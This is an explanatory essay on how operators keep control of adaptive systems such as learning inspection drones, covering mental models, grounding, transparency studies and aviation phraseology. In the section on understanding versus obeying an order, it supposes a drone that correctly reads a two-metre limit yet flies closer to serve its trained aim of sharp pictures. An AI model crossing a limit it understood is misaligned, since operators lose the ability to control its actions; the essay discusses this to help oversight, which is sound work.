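# Shared vocabulary and mental models for human control of adaptive systems

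## Operators, adaptive systems and the models people hold of them

People supervise many machines that they do not work by hand. A pilot sets an altitude and the autopilot flies to it, a driver lets the car hold its lane, and a technician watches a chemical plant that runs itself for most of a shift. Engineers call this supervisory control. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) explains that the automation controls the process from moment to moment, while the operator sets the goals, monitors whether the process is running normally, and diagnoses and intervenes when it is not. An operator is the person who directs or supervises a system while it works and can intervene.

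An operator controls a machine through her beliefs about it and the words and signals she exchanges with it. If the machine's behaviour stays the same, the beliefs and words she learned in training can remain valid. An adaptive system is one whose behaviour changes after it enters service, because it switches modes, learns or receives new software. An operator's knowledge of such a system can go out of date while she is still acting on it. This can happen without any fault, and her screen may not show it.

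### The control loop

In this invented example, an operator at an offshore gas plant directs a handful of inspection drones. The drones photograph the pipework, and a fault detector, an image classifier trained on labelled photographs, marks spots that look like corrosion, cracks or leaks. Inspectors later review the marks, confirming some, removing others and adding faults the detector missed. Once a week the plant retrains the detector on these corrections. The operator doesn't correct the marks herself, but she relies mostly on them to decide where the drones fly next.

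Say the detector has marked corrosion on a flange, a bolted joint between two pipes, and the operator wants a second look. She reads the state of the system: the nearest drone is hovering, its battery is at 60 per cent, and its status line shows "inspect". She predicts that on the order "close pass" the drone will fly to about two metres from the flange, take new pictures and return to its route, and that the detector will mark the flange again if the rust is real. She gives the order, compares the result with her prediction, and starts the next round from there.

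Safety engineers describe much the same loop. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018), a set of slides that teaches a hazard analysis method, places a "process model" inside the controller. This model contains the controller's beliefs about the system's current state, how that state can change and the required relationships among its variables. Feedback updates these beliefs, and the controller uses them to choose its next action. So a wrong belief can lead an operator to give a dangerous instruction even when they reason well and all the equipment works.

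Each step in the drone example depends on a belief of this kind and on words that mean the same thing to the operator and in the system. The status "inspect" is useful to the operator only if she knows what a drone does in that state. Her prediction comes entirely from her mental model. The order "close pass" has to refer to the same manoeuvre, at the same distance, for her and for the flight software. The comparison is especially prone to error because it needs both a sound prediction and a word whose meaning stays stable. Suppose the inspectors have spent a month deleting marks for light surface rust, since nobody repairs it, and the retrained detector stops marking it. The operator had half suspected that the first mark was a shadow. When the new pictures come back without marks, she reads that as "no corrosion" and wrongly concludes that her guess was right, and no alarm alerts her to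 the error.

### Three ways a system changes

Designers program some changes in advance. The drones, for instance, break off and fly home when the wind passes a set limit. In *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration*, Holter and El-Assady (2024) used a literature survey and interviews with nine researchers to build a scheme for describing such systems. They call this arrangement pre-determined, and their example is a car that a human drives in the city and an AI drives on the highway. The alternative in their scheme is negotiated control, where human and machine settle who does what as they work, though designers must still set the terms of the negotiation in advance. An operator can learn fixed switching rules from a manual but still lose track of which state the system is in, which is called mode confusion.

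The National Academies use "adaptive automation" for automation that changes its own performance or level of automation in response to time, the state of the human or some other preset feature, and "adaptable automation" for automation that the human switches. The terms are easy to confuse because both kinds are "adaptive systems" in the broad sense, along with systems that learn and systems that receive new software. The narrower distinction still matters to the operator because, if she switches the automation herself, she at least knows about the change when it happens.

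Learning in service is harder to follow. The system changes its own parameters, or its engineers retrain it, using data it processes in use or its user's behaviour. Holter and El-Assady describe a system for sorting a collection of texts into topics, in which six AI agents assist an analyst. At first the analyst guides the process and the agents only gather data. Once the agents have learned the analyst's preferences, they begin to make changes on their own. Learning therefore also changes the division of labour, at a time that a manual could not have specified. Holter and El-Assady assume that a human always learns something from working with a system too, but concede that they have no good way to model this.

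An update is when the maker or maintainer replaces the software or the learned model. Leveson's safety engineering textbook, *Engineering a Safer World*, explains why software makes this so easy. A program is the design of a machine separated from its physical form, so loading different instructions turns the same computer into a different machine. Redesigning a mechanical autopilot meant building new hardware, which an operator could see. After a software update, the drones and their console may look the same as before, but "hold position" may work differently in a crosswind.

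These changes differ in who could warn the operator. The designers know every switching rule, and the maker at least knows the date and purpose of an update. After retraining, possibly nobody knows what has changed until someone tests for it. The inspectors at the plant know their own corrections, but not how a month of them has changed the detector.

An operator's expectations can also fail when the system has not changed. The National Academies define model drift as a change over time in the relationship between input and output data that makes a model's predictions less accurate. If the plant repaints its pipes, the detector may do badly on new photographs even though its parameters are the same.

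### What the operator knows, and what the team knows together

A mental model is a person's lasting, simplified knowledge of how something works, which she uses to explain and predict it. People need the simplification because nobody could supervise a gas plant by thinking through every valve. The idea that people carry small working models of the world in their heads goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of the field, credits Philip Johnson-Laird with developing the idea into a theory in the early 1980s.

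People can operate machines without any such model. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, an early survey from the National Research Council, describes users of a university computer who printed their files by typing two memorised lines of near-nonsense. They knew only the sequence and where to put the file name. Someone with a mental model can "run" it, trying out an action in her head before she commits to it, and can work out how to do a task she has never done. When the system changes, a memorised sequence stops working, and someone who knows only the sequence has nothing from which to work out why.

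Authors disagree about how much to count as part of a mental model. The National Academies adopt a definition by Rouse and Morris that includes descriptions of a system's purpose and form. The National Research Council survey excludes both as shallow and of little help in doing the work. That may be right for a word processor that doesn't change, but purpose seems worth keeping for a system that learns. An operator who knows that a detector is being retrained to make fewer marks that inspectors reject can guess which way its behavior will change, even if she knows nothing about how it classifies an image.

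Situation awareness is knowledge of what is happening now, what it means and what will happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley, who developed the concept, treats these as three levels, each dependent on the one before. The definition resembles that of a mental model, and *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* criticises some studies for claiming to have found a person's mental model when they had only found what she knew at that moment. The review distinguishes the two by duration. A mental model stays in long-term memory whatever the person is doing, while situation awareness arises when she applies the model to what she sees in a particular situation. An outdated model can therefore spoil situation awareness even in a very attentive operator, because she can perceive every mark on the screen correctly and still misjudge what the marks mean and how the drones will respond to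 them.

A shared mental model is the part of team members' mental models that gives them compatible expectations about the task and each other. It usually covers the task, the equipment, the teammates and how the team works together. The National Academies define it by consistency, the degree to which teammates' models agree. At the plant, the inspector knows what rust does to steel, and the operator knows how a drone handles in wind. Their models don't need to agree on everything, but they do need to expect the same thing to happen when a flange is marked.

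Common ground goes beyond matching mental models because each party must also know that the other has the knowledge they need to work together. The National Academies take their definition from Klein, Feltovich and Woods, who describe it as the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that interdependent action requires. Suppose the operator and the inspector have each found out separately that the detector now ignores surface rust. Their models match, but if the operator does not know that the inspector knows, she cannot safely write "clear" in the handover log, because she cannot tell how he will read it. The literature distinguishes these concepts only loosely, and the National Academies' entry for common ground refers the reader to shared situation awareness and shared mental models.

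### Whose model of what

Discussion of "the model" of a system quickly becomes confused unless it is clear whose model is meant. In his 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman distinguishes four things and gives each a symbol.

| Norman's term | Symbol | In the drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Target system | t | The drones, their software and the detector as they are this week |
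| Conceptual model, which designers, engineers or teachers devise | C(t) | The maker's specification and the training course that follows it |
| User's mental model | M(t) | What the operator believes the drones and the detector will do |
| Scientist's conceptualisation of the mental model | C(M(t)) | What a psychologist concludes after interviewing the operator |

The conceptual model should be accurate, consistent and complete. The mental model usually is not, and Norman asks only that it be functional. He watched people do arithmetic on three types of pocket calculator while they thought aloud. Only one type needed clearing before a new problem, but people cleared all three, often pressing the button several times in case a press had not registered. Norman thinks this habit is sensible because people can follow one rule for every calculator instead of remembering which type needs clearing.

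He observed people using calculators and did not run an experiment on control rooms, but two of his points apply fairly well to adaptive systems. He found that people confuse similar devices because mental models lack firm boundaries. An update creates the same risk of confusion, because it replaces the machine behind the console with a nearly identical one. He also asks for observability, meaning that the states in a person's model should correspond to things she can observe about the system. A retrained detector gives her very little to observe. As the last row of the table indicates, nobody can observe M(t) directly, so every finding about what operators believe is a finding about a researcher's reconstruction of those beliefs.

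*Engineering a Safer World* follows three of Norman's four things over time. The designer's model is made before the plant exists and represents ideals or averages. For example, it gives a valve an average closing time, while the real valves close at a range of speeds. Operators learn from training based on the designer's model, and then from experience with the plant as it was actually built. The plant keeps changing, and the people who write the procedures revise them periodically and always late. In Leveson's account, operators can discover that their models need revising only by experimenting, so they must occasionally cross the limits of safe behaviour to learn where those limits now lie. Designers who automate heavily tend to remove the chance to experiment, and then blame operators for acting on a model that was wrong but reasonable given what they had seen.

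The word "only" seems too strong, because a maker can tell operators what an update changed, and a plant can test a retrained detector on old photographs before anyone relies on it. But the maker's notice is based on the maker's own conceptual model of the system, which may be wrong. And offshore, operators can lose a drone by experimenting at the limits.

### Compatible representations as a condition of control

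If control depends on both people's beliefs and a system's programmed assumptions, it matters whether the two fit. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) makes this fit a requirement. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and its core idea is that people should remain in control of such systems and so morally responsible for what they do. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven had earlier set two necessary conditions for such control. The system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances (tracking), and at least one person who designs or uses it must properly understand its behaviour, capabilities and possible effects (tracing).

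Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn these into four properties that engineers can work towards. One is that humans and AI agents have "appropriate and mutually compatible representations" of the system they form and of its context. These representations should cover the tasks, roles, desired outcomes, environment, and each side's abilities and limits. The word "representation" is useful because it fits a machine, where it may amount to one stored value recording who is steering.

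In their example, a driver believes that the automated car has control, while the car's software records the driver as in control. Both may be working normally, yet nobody is driving the car. The opposite mismatch, in which both steer, is probably less dangerous because the driver can feel the wheel resist her.

The group developed its properties through structured brainstorming across several disciplines and illustrated them with two scenarios, so the support for them is conceptual. The car example shows that a single incompatible belief about who is in charge can defeat control altogether, but not how much else has to match. Matching beliefs are also not enough, because driver and car could agree that the car is in charge on a road that the car cannot handle. The word "appropriate" has to cover this case, and the group also proposes a separate property under which nobody should hold more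 authority than they have the ability to use.

The car in Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' own scenario seems to fall short. Its driver must stay alert at all times and take over on request, but the car does not actively monitor the driver's state, so it has no representation of whether the person about to receive control is awake.

In their other scenario, the problem lies in words rather than beliefs. An employer uses software to score video interviews for traits such as creativity. The software learned from interviews with current employees and from those employees' annual evaluations, so "creativity" in its output means whatever correlated with a good evaluation at that firm. Applicants and the manager who sets the pass mark may each mean something else by it. The paper calls for all three to align on what competence means for the job, just as the drone operator has reason to want agreement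 on what "corrosion" means.

They say that how detailed a representation should be depends on the context. A car approaching a pedestrian may need to represent only the person's position and path, or also their height, age and intentions. Designers have to determine how much detail each side needs before they can decide what the two must communicate, and when.

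## What operator and system have to tell each other

Before the operator can rely on the order "close pass", she needs confirmation that it reached the drone, that the software has picked out the flange she meant, and that the drone can fly there. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, explain how people settle such matters in conversation through grounding, the exchange by which they check that they have understood a message well enough to act on it.

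### One order, step by step

Clark and Brennan divide every contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it, and the first person registers that evidence. In a recorded conversation they analyse, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?" and he says "yeah" before she answers no. Alan spoke the whole question at the start, but he did not succeed in asking it until Barbara showed that she had understood.

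Meanwhile, the listener can be in any of four states. In state 0, she has not noticed the utterance. In state 1, she has noticed it but not heard it properly. In state 2, she has heard it correctly but not understood what the speaker meant, and in state 3 she has understood. The distinction is useful for machines because states 0, 1 and 2 each call for a different remedy. Suppose the drone operator types "close pass, flange 14". If the radio link is down, the drone is in state 0. If the message arrives garbled, it is in state 1. If the words arrive intact but the plant has a flange 14 on each of two decks, and the software picks the wrong one, the drone is in state 2. If the console then displays "order received", that is accurate, but a busy operator can easily take it to mean that the drone has understood the order.

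People usually want positive evidence that they have been understood, not just the absence of a complaint. Clark and Brennan describe three common kinds: acknowledgements such as "uh huh" or a nod, a relevant next turn, and continued attention. On the console, "order received" is an acknowledgement, and a steady stream of position updates is roughly equivalent to continued attention. The relevant next turn is a displayed route that ends at the right flange, or the drone turning towards it. This is the best of the three for the operator because it would reveal a wrong interpretation. It also avoids an endless series of acknowledgements, each needing its own, because it shows understanding of the last contribution while starting the next.

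The parties stop checking when they believe they have understood each other "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The criterion depends on what they are doing. When the identity of an object matters, people often name it first and wait. An expert helping a novice assemble a pump mentioned the spout, heard "okay", and only then explained where to put it. A console can copy this by highlighting the flange on a map before the operator picks a manoeuvre. When the exact words matter, people repeat them. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated more than 70 per cent of the numbers they were given, and pilots are required to read back clearances. The two sides can also apply different criteria. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who keeps testing whether his five-year-old has understood an instruction long after the boy is satisfied.

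Their account concerns people, who hold beliefs about each other's beliefs, which flight software probably doesn't. The two phases still apply if "understanding" means that the software has matched the order to the right object and the right manoeuvre. But a human partner shares the work of noticing trouble, while with a simple machine almost all of it falls to the operator and whoever designed her console.

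### How the medium changes the cost

In conversation, people often leave sentences half-finished or descriptions vague, and the other person helps to complete them. Clark and Brennan explain this by the principle of least collaborative effort, under which people try to minimise their combined work. A rough description and a quick correction often take less work than a perfect description.

Which ways of communicating take little effort depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan compare media by eight properties: whether the parties share the same surroundings, see each other, hear each other, receive messages as they are produced, can both send at once, keep their turns in order, can look back at earlier messages, and can revise a message before sending it. On a telephone call, the parties hear each other immediately and take turns in order, but they have no record to look back at. A letter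 can be reread, and revised before it is sent, but it has none of the other six properties.

These differences change eleven burdens of communication. The speaker has to formulate and produce a message, and the listener has to receive and understand it. Both have to deal with starting an exchange, delay, poor timing, changing speakers, pointing at or showing things, faults and repairs. Reducing one burden often increases another. Someone writing a letter can spend an hour on a sentence because the reader never notices the pause, while in speech even a short silence can suggest that the speaker has dropped out. A listener can correct a spoken slip within a second, but a correction by letter may take days. People therefore take more care before they send a message, and Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, notes that they ground larger instalments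 in email and letters than in speech.

While a drone is on a live link, the operator can give an order in small pieces and watch the drone's response to each. If the drone is about to fly behind a steel deck and lose contact for ten minutes, she won't be able to correct a misunderstanding during that time, so the console should show her the complete plan and have her confirm it before the drone leaves.

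A further difference, which Clark and Brennan had no reason to discuss, is that a machine can produce a thousand status messages with almost no effort, but reading them takes the operator time and effort. Minimising their joint effort therefore mostly means minimising the operator's.

### What has to pass in each direction

In the drone example, the operator and the system need to exchange nine kinds of information. Each is worth sending only if it helps the operator make a decision.

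| Information | Operator to system | System to operator | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find out whether flange 14 is corroded | The goal the software is working towards | Whether to correct the task |
| Constraints | Stay two metres from the pipe | Wind and battery limits that rule out some routes | Whether to relax or change the order |
| Current state | "Busy with another drone" | Position, battery level, mode | Whether to act now or wait |
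| Plan | The order in which to visit the flanges | The route and the next manoeuvre | Whether to approve, alter or stop it |
| Reasons | "The last picture was in shadow" | Why the drone is taking the longer route | Whether to accept a recommendation |
| Limits of ability | What she cannot see from the console | The detector does badly on wet steel | Whether to send a drone or a person |
| Uncertainty | "Probably flange 14, possibly 15" | How likely the mark is to be corrosion | Whether to ask for a second look |
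| Authority | Who may order a drone closer than two metres | Who or what has control at the moment | Whether to take over |
| Changes | Painters recoated the pipes last week | The plant has retrained the detector | Whether to recheck before relying on it |

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, summarises a scheme by Lyons (2013) that covers much of this. Lyons separates what a robot should convey about itself from what it should convey about its understanding of the human. About itself, the robot should convey its purpose, its current task and progress, how it makes decisions, and what it senses in its surroundings. To illustrate how a robot makes decisions, Lyons describes one that locates emergency zones by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who knows this and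 learns that someone has tampered with the ground sensors has a good reason to take over, which they would not have if they saw only the zones on a map.

The second heading, which is easier to forget, covers who is responsible for which task and the operator's condition, such as fatigue or distress. Lyons suggests that a robot that detects fatigue could alert the operator and recommend that it take on more of the work, or even take control if the operator's limitations endanger safety. Taking control changes the authority row of the table, so the operator has to know beforehand that it can happen. Otherwise the system creates the same mismatch as in the example of the car and driver, where each acted as if the other were in control.

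The last row matters most for an adaptive system, but Lyons gives it no heading of its own. It is also the hardest to fill in after retraining, when perhaps nobody knows yet what has changed.

### Ten challenges and three requirements

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) ask why partners would bother to send each other messages. They argue that people who work together enter into a "Basic Compact", a mostly unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals, repair misunderstandings when they notice them, and give warning before dropping out. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital switches on the emergency blinkers to warn other drivers that they can no longer count on her following the usual rules. Joint work also requires that the parties can predict and direct each other, and that they maintain common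 ground.

They use this to derive ten challenges for an "agent", meaning a robot or program that acts with some independence. A decade later, *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) groups most of them under three requirements that an engineer can design for.

| | What Klein and colleagues ask of the agent | Requirement in coactive design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enter into a Basic Compact | Predictability |
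| 2 | Model the other participants' intentions and actions | Predictability |
| 3 | Be predictable, and predict others | Predictability |
| 4 | Accept direction | Directability |
| 5 | Make its status and intentions obvious | Observability |
| 6 | Notice and interpret the signals of others | Observability |
| 7 | Negotiate goals | Directability |
| 8 | Treat planning as joint and always open to revision | All of the method |
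| 9 | Help to manage attention | Observability |
| 10 | Help to keep the cost of coordination down | Not directly addressed |

Observability means making the relevant parts of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the team, task and environment, visible to others. Predictability means acting regularly enough that others can rely on one's actions when they plan. Directability means being able to direct others and take direction from them. The earlier *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) named only observability and directability, and counted seeing what a machine will do next as part of observability. Separating predictability from observability helps with adaptive systems, because a retrained detector can be fully observable, with every mark on the screen, and still surprise the operator.

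Klein and colleagues anticipated this problem. Making agents more adaptable, they note, might make them less predictable, and operators may hesitate to adjust their own habits to a system that keeps adjusting to them. The third challenge is therefore in tension with the reason for building an adaptive system.

Johnson and colleagues call their method coactive design because it starts from how the parties depend on each other. A blind person depends on a guide dog to find the way, but once she has the dog, she also needs to control where it leads her. Automation generally creates new needs like this, and designers who look only at the original task miss them. Some dependencies are optional. When a teammate mentions that it has started to rain, the others could have noticed the rain themselves, but Johnson and colleagues think such extras often distinguish great teams from good ones. They also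 warn that too much information can be as harmful as too little, and tell designers to aim for enough of each requirement to support the relationships they have chosen.

Both frameworks rest mainly on argument and on cases from the field. Johnson and colleagues cite a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen in which scientists directed a robot in a desert they could not see. The scientists lacked the context to sort out problems and were unsure why the robot had made certain decisions. The case illustrates what goes wrong without observability, but it doesn't show how much observability a designer should provide.

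### What transparency does to accuracy and workload

Experiments on "transparency" come closer to answering that. Most build on a model from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report. The model adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to what an interface should show. Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions (for the drone, "flying to flange 14"). Level 2 is its reasoning and the constraints it took into account ("approaching from the north because of the wind"). Level 3 is what it projects will happen, with the chance of success and the uncertainty in that projection ("70 per cent chance of a usable picture").

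Unlike Endsley, Chen and colleagues do not require each level to build on the one before, since an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. They also do not expect transparency to always increase trust, because someone who can see that a system is unreliable ought to trust it less. They expect more information to increase workload because the operator has more to read, though a display could offset part of this by doing calculations for her.

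Early results were mixed. Bhaskara reviewed five studies and found that displaying an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, though in some of the studies further information reduced performance. Workload and response time did not seem to change. The results for trust conflicted. In one study, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty. In another, displaying the agent's reasoning raised trust but displaying uncertainty did not.

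In a later experiment, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 2024) had 131 undergraduates complete 200 simulated missions each. Students had up to 25 seconds per mission to choose between two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect the vehicle, adjusting for factors such as rain. A decision aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. The display showed how much weight the aid gave each criterion, and on half the missions it also showed which factors the aid had included and how it had calculated each score. The aid erred by leaving out a factor or miscalculating its effect, so a careful student could spot the mistake on the fuller display.

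With the fuller display, students accepted correct advice about 91 per cent of the time, up from about 86. They rejected wrong advice at essentially the same rate, 73 per cent against 72. Correct decisions took 10.7 seconds on average, down from 11.7. Workload, which students rated from 1 to 10 after each mission, fell slightly from 4.52 to 4.24, even though more information would be expected to mean more work. The graphs may have reduced the arithmetic students had to do.

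Weighting these rates by how often the aid was right gives about 82.5 per cent correct choices with the sparse display and 86.5 with the full one. The same students had averaged about 83 per cent on 20 practice missions without the aid. The comparison is rough, since the practice was short and came first, but it suggests that the aid improved their choices only when they could see its workings.

Adding confidence labels to the aid's advice had no overall effect on any outcome. About half the students saw advice labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and were correctly told in training that this meant it was right 90 or 60 per cent of the time. The labels changed how much students relied on the aid, but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. When the label was "highly" confident, they accepted more of the aid's correct advice (91 per cent against 87) but caught fewer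 of its mistakes (64 per cent against 74).

Letting operators choose how much information to see did not improve their use of an automated aid in two experiments. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 73 students and then another 88, using an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time. The students asked for the fuller display on 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, and about a fifth of them never asked for it. In the first experiment, they reported a higher workload when they had the choice. Keeping the fuller display always on did not improve overall accuracy in these experiments, but it did in the research group's pooled results on this task to date.

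The case for transparency is therefore reasonable but narrow. The participants were students who made a series of isolated choices, using an aid that worked the same way throughout. Other research often has the same form. In six (35 per cent) of the studies that the review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* covers, participants responded to proposals from automation. An operator on a long shift also has to notice when there is something to decide and, if the system is adaptive, when the quality of its advice has changed. The finding most relevant to her is that the students accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations despite having the evidence in front of them.

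### When to speak

A badly timed message can do more harm than good. Klein and colleagues describe automation that compensates for ice on an aircraft's wing without letting the crew know. The pilots do not learn of the problem until the automation is close to the limit of what it can correct, so they take over late and unprepared. The usual remedy is an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold. According to Klein and colleagues, in practice such alarms tend to sound too early, and so interrupt constantly, or too late, when little time remains to act.

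Suppose the drone's software is unsure which of two flanges the operator means, a wasted flight takes six minutes, and answering a question takes her fifteen seconds. If the chance of error is 10 per cent, the expected loss from not asking is 36 seconds, so the software should ask. If the chance is 2 per cent, the expected loss is about 7 seconds, so it should fly without asking. But if she is busy steering another drone away from a crane, the software should not ask even at 10 per cent, because a fifteen-second interruption would then do far more harm. To time its messages well, a system would need to estimate its own chance of error, the stakes, and what the operator is doing.

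Some designers have proposed giving this job to a separate program that manages communication for the whole team. Klein and colleagues cite the "collaboration management agents" of James Allen and George Ferguson. Such an agent keeps track of the goals, the overall situation and the plan's progress, detects failures that are becoming likely, evaluates whether proposed changes would work, and reassigns tasks. It also fits the form of a message to the recipient, using graphics for a person and another format for a robot. The description does not include tracking whether a particular person is overloaded at a given moment, which Lyons's scheme requires and which researchers have tried to infer from physiological measurements.

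People who work together need this too. During an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, and the brigade commander phoned a staff member to make sure he had seen it. The display had presented the information to everyone but gave the commander no evidence that anyone had accepted it, so he ended up doing an aide's work.

### Language models that do not ask

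Operators increasingly give orders in ordinary language to large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text. This makes orders easier to give but leaves more room for misunderstanding. A person who receives a vague request will often ask what the speaker means. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh et al., 2023) measured whether models do the same. The study gave models real conversations between people up to a certain point and compared each model's next turn with what the human had said there. It counted "grounding acts", which include clarifying and follow-up questions. On average, the models' turns were 77.5 per cent less likely than the humans' to contain one.

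They link the gap to training, in which models learn to act directly on a user's command without first establishing common ground. One of their settings was emotional support, where a human supporter spends several turns finding out what is wrong before offering anything.

The figure describes models from 2023 and should not be applied to those of 2026, which differ in training and ability. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) adds a benchmark for this kind of failure, so developers can test newer models instead of assuming that the gap has closed or stayed the same. Even then, the number of questions a model asks is only a proxy for understanding. As the flange calculation shows, a model sometimes needs to ask nothing, and one that asked about everything would be tiresome to supervise. A more informative measure would be whether a model asks when a wrong guess would have serious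 consequences.

### Understanding an order and obeying it

An order can fail even when grounding succeeds completely. Clark and Brennan use "acceptance" to mean that the listener shows she has understood, so she could accept a request in that sense and then refuse it. Klein and colleagues distinguish understanding from agreement in their first challenge. An agent must understand the joint goals and agree to them, and it must be able to signal when it is unable or unwilling to take part fully.

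Suppose the operator's order includes "stay two metres from the pipe". The drone's software represents the limit correctly and the console repeats it correctly, but the drone still moves in to a metre and a half because its makers trained it to take sharp pictures, and closer pictures are sharper. The operator sees only that the drone came too close, which isn't enough to tell whether the software misread the limit or read it correctly and didn't keep to it.

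When a system crosses a limit, the operator needs to know whether it misread the limit or read it correctly and crossed it anyway. Clearer words will help with a misreading. Otherwise, repeating the order more carefully wastes time, and she needs to restrict the system or take it out of service. Asking the system to restate the limit can reveal a misunderstanding, but a correct answer shows only that it can produce the right words. Its behavior over many orders, including some where obeying sets back its other aims, is better evidence.

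Klein and colleagues describe one safeguard, which they call a policy. It is an explicit bound on behaviour that people can change while the system runs, without rewriting its code and without needing the governed component to cooperate. At the gas plant, a separate controller could enforce a policy by cutting in whenever a drone comes within two metres of live equipment. This will protect the plant only if "live equipment" covers the same pipes for the person who writes the policy, the operator who relies on it and the controller that enforces it.

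## What a shared vocabulary contains

An electrician uses "live equipment" to mean equipment that carries an electric current, while a process engineer at a gas plant may use it to mean any pipe under pressure. Suppose the engineer writes a rule that drones must stay two metres from live equipment, and an electrician lists the equipment for the controller that enforces it. The drones will then keep their distance from the switchboards but not from the gas pipes, even though both people used the term correctly for their trade.

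Everyday words cause the same trouble. An air traffic controller who tells a pilot on the ground to "hold position" wants the aircraft to stop, but a pilot who holds in the air flies an oval circuit around a fixed point. On a hospital ward, "hold" beside a drug's name means the nurse should not give it. "Cleared to land" gives a pilot permission, a medical team about to use a defibrillator calls "clear" so that everyone steps back from the patient, and soldiers searching a building call a room "clear" once they have found nobody in it. "Safe" on a rifle is a lever position, while on a maintenance job it may mean that someone has cut the power and tested that it is off.

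A controlled vocabulary is a limited set of words or signals, each with one agreed meaning in a given setting. Designers can't simply borrow a vocabulary from the closest trade. For example, the aviation term "hold" is ambiguous for a drone, which can either stop in mid-air or fly a circuit.

### Three tests and eight kinds of word

A good term has one meaning in its setting, names a condition the system can detect, and points to something the operator can do. On the drone console, "safe" would fail all three tests, because it's unclear who or what is safe, no sensor measures it, and the operator has no particular response to it. "Battery reserve" could pass, because the makers can define it as a charge below 30 per cent, the drone can measure that, and the operator can send the drone home.

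When a name for an object or place fails, it is usually because the name could refer to more than one thing. "Flange 14" is ambiguous because each deck has one. "Upper 14" refers to only one flange, which the software can look up in a register of flanges and their positions. "The rusty one by the ladder" may be clear to two people who stood there yesterday, but the software can't look it up. A learned detector may also respond to patterns that have no ordinary name, and researchers have begun to coin words for some of these.

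The number of names for states and modes matters as much as the choice of words. A mode is a state that determines what a given input does. If pushing the control stick moves a drone while it hovers but only turns its camera while it follows a route, using the single status "flying" for both will mislead the operator. But each extra name is one more thing to learn. Engineers have formal methods for testing whether a set of names makes enough distinctions.

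A word for an action should include the point at which the action ends. With "Look at upper 14", the operator can't tell whether the drone will then wait, return to its route or keep looking until its battery runs low. Constraints also need an end, a number and a reference point. "Stay two metres from the pipe" could refer to the drone's centre or to the tips of its rotors. If the operator thinks the limit lasts for the whole shift but the software drops it after each order, the operator will expect a limit on the second flight that the software no longer applies.

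Words for confidence are vague in ordinary speech, where "probably" can mean anything from slightly better than even to nearly certain. Tying each word to a frequency fixes its meaning, but such labels did not help students in a study by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tell good advice from bad. A confidence word for the drones should therefore come with an instruction, such as to check any mark labelled doubtful a second time.

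Words for authority and handover need a reply before they take effect. In a cockpit with two pilots, the one handing over says "you have control" and keeps flying until the other replies "I have control". Software can copy this by updating its record of who is steering only after the other party confirms.

Words for failure and repair need to distinguish situations that call for different remedies. An operator can move on if a picture shows no corrosion, but she has to take another if it is too dark to judge. A console that displays "no mark" in both cases hides the difference. Radio users have separate terms for this reason: "say again" for a message they did not catch and "correction" for a mistake in their own.

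Words for changes in the system itself are the easiest to leave out. Airports solve a similar problem by broadcasting a recording of the weather and the runways in use, and labeling each new version with the next letter of the alphabet. When a pilot calls in with "information Bravo", the controller knows whether she has heard the latest version. A drone console could similarly show a letter for the current version of the detector, and the operator could compare it with the letter of the version she last checked.

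### Radio phrases and read-back

Aviation shows how much can depend on a single word. At Tenerife in 1977, the crew of a Boeing 747 radioed that they were "now at take-off". The controller took this to mean that they were waiting at the end of the runway, but the aircraft was already moving. It hit another 747 in the fog, and 583 people died. In standard phraseology, controllers and pilots now use "take-off" only for the clearance itself, or for cancelling it, and say "departure" at all other times.

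The phrases also distinguish between kinds of acknowledgement. "Roger" means only that the speaker has received the whole message, while "wilco" means that she has understood it and will comply. The drone console's "order received" confirms only receipt, as "roger" does.

The controller gives the aircraft's call sign and the instruction, the pilot reads back the most important parts with the call sign, and the controller listens for mistakes. AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes* explains that, in American guidance, pilots "should" read back altitudes, headings and runways under a manual of good practice, while a binding order requires controllers to make sure that what they hear is correct.

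*SCOPE* (2026), which tests a language model as a monitor of these exchanges, gives an example of a reply with two mistakes. A controller told flight CCA 118 to turn right to a heading of 330 degrees. The pilot read back "turn right 30" and gave the call sign as CCA 1118. The lost digit also made the heading ambiguous, because "right 30" could mean a compass heading of 030 or a turn of thirty degrees. One component of the monitoring system, which the paper calls a plug-in, passed the read-back as correct, but the language model flagged it.

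*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) has a language model classify read-backs by type of error and by risk. Leaving out an altitude, heading or runway counts as critical, as does a wrong call sign. Leaving out a speed or radio frequency is one grade lower. The scheme has a separate class for dropped conditions, such as the "when" in an instruction to descend when the aircraft reaches a certain point.

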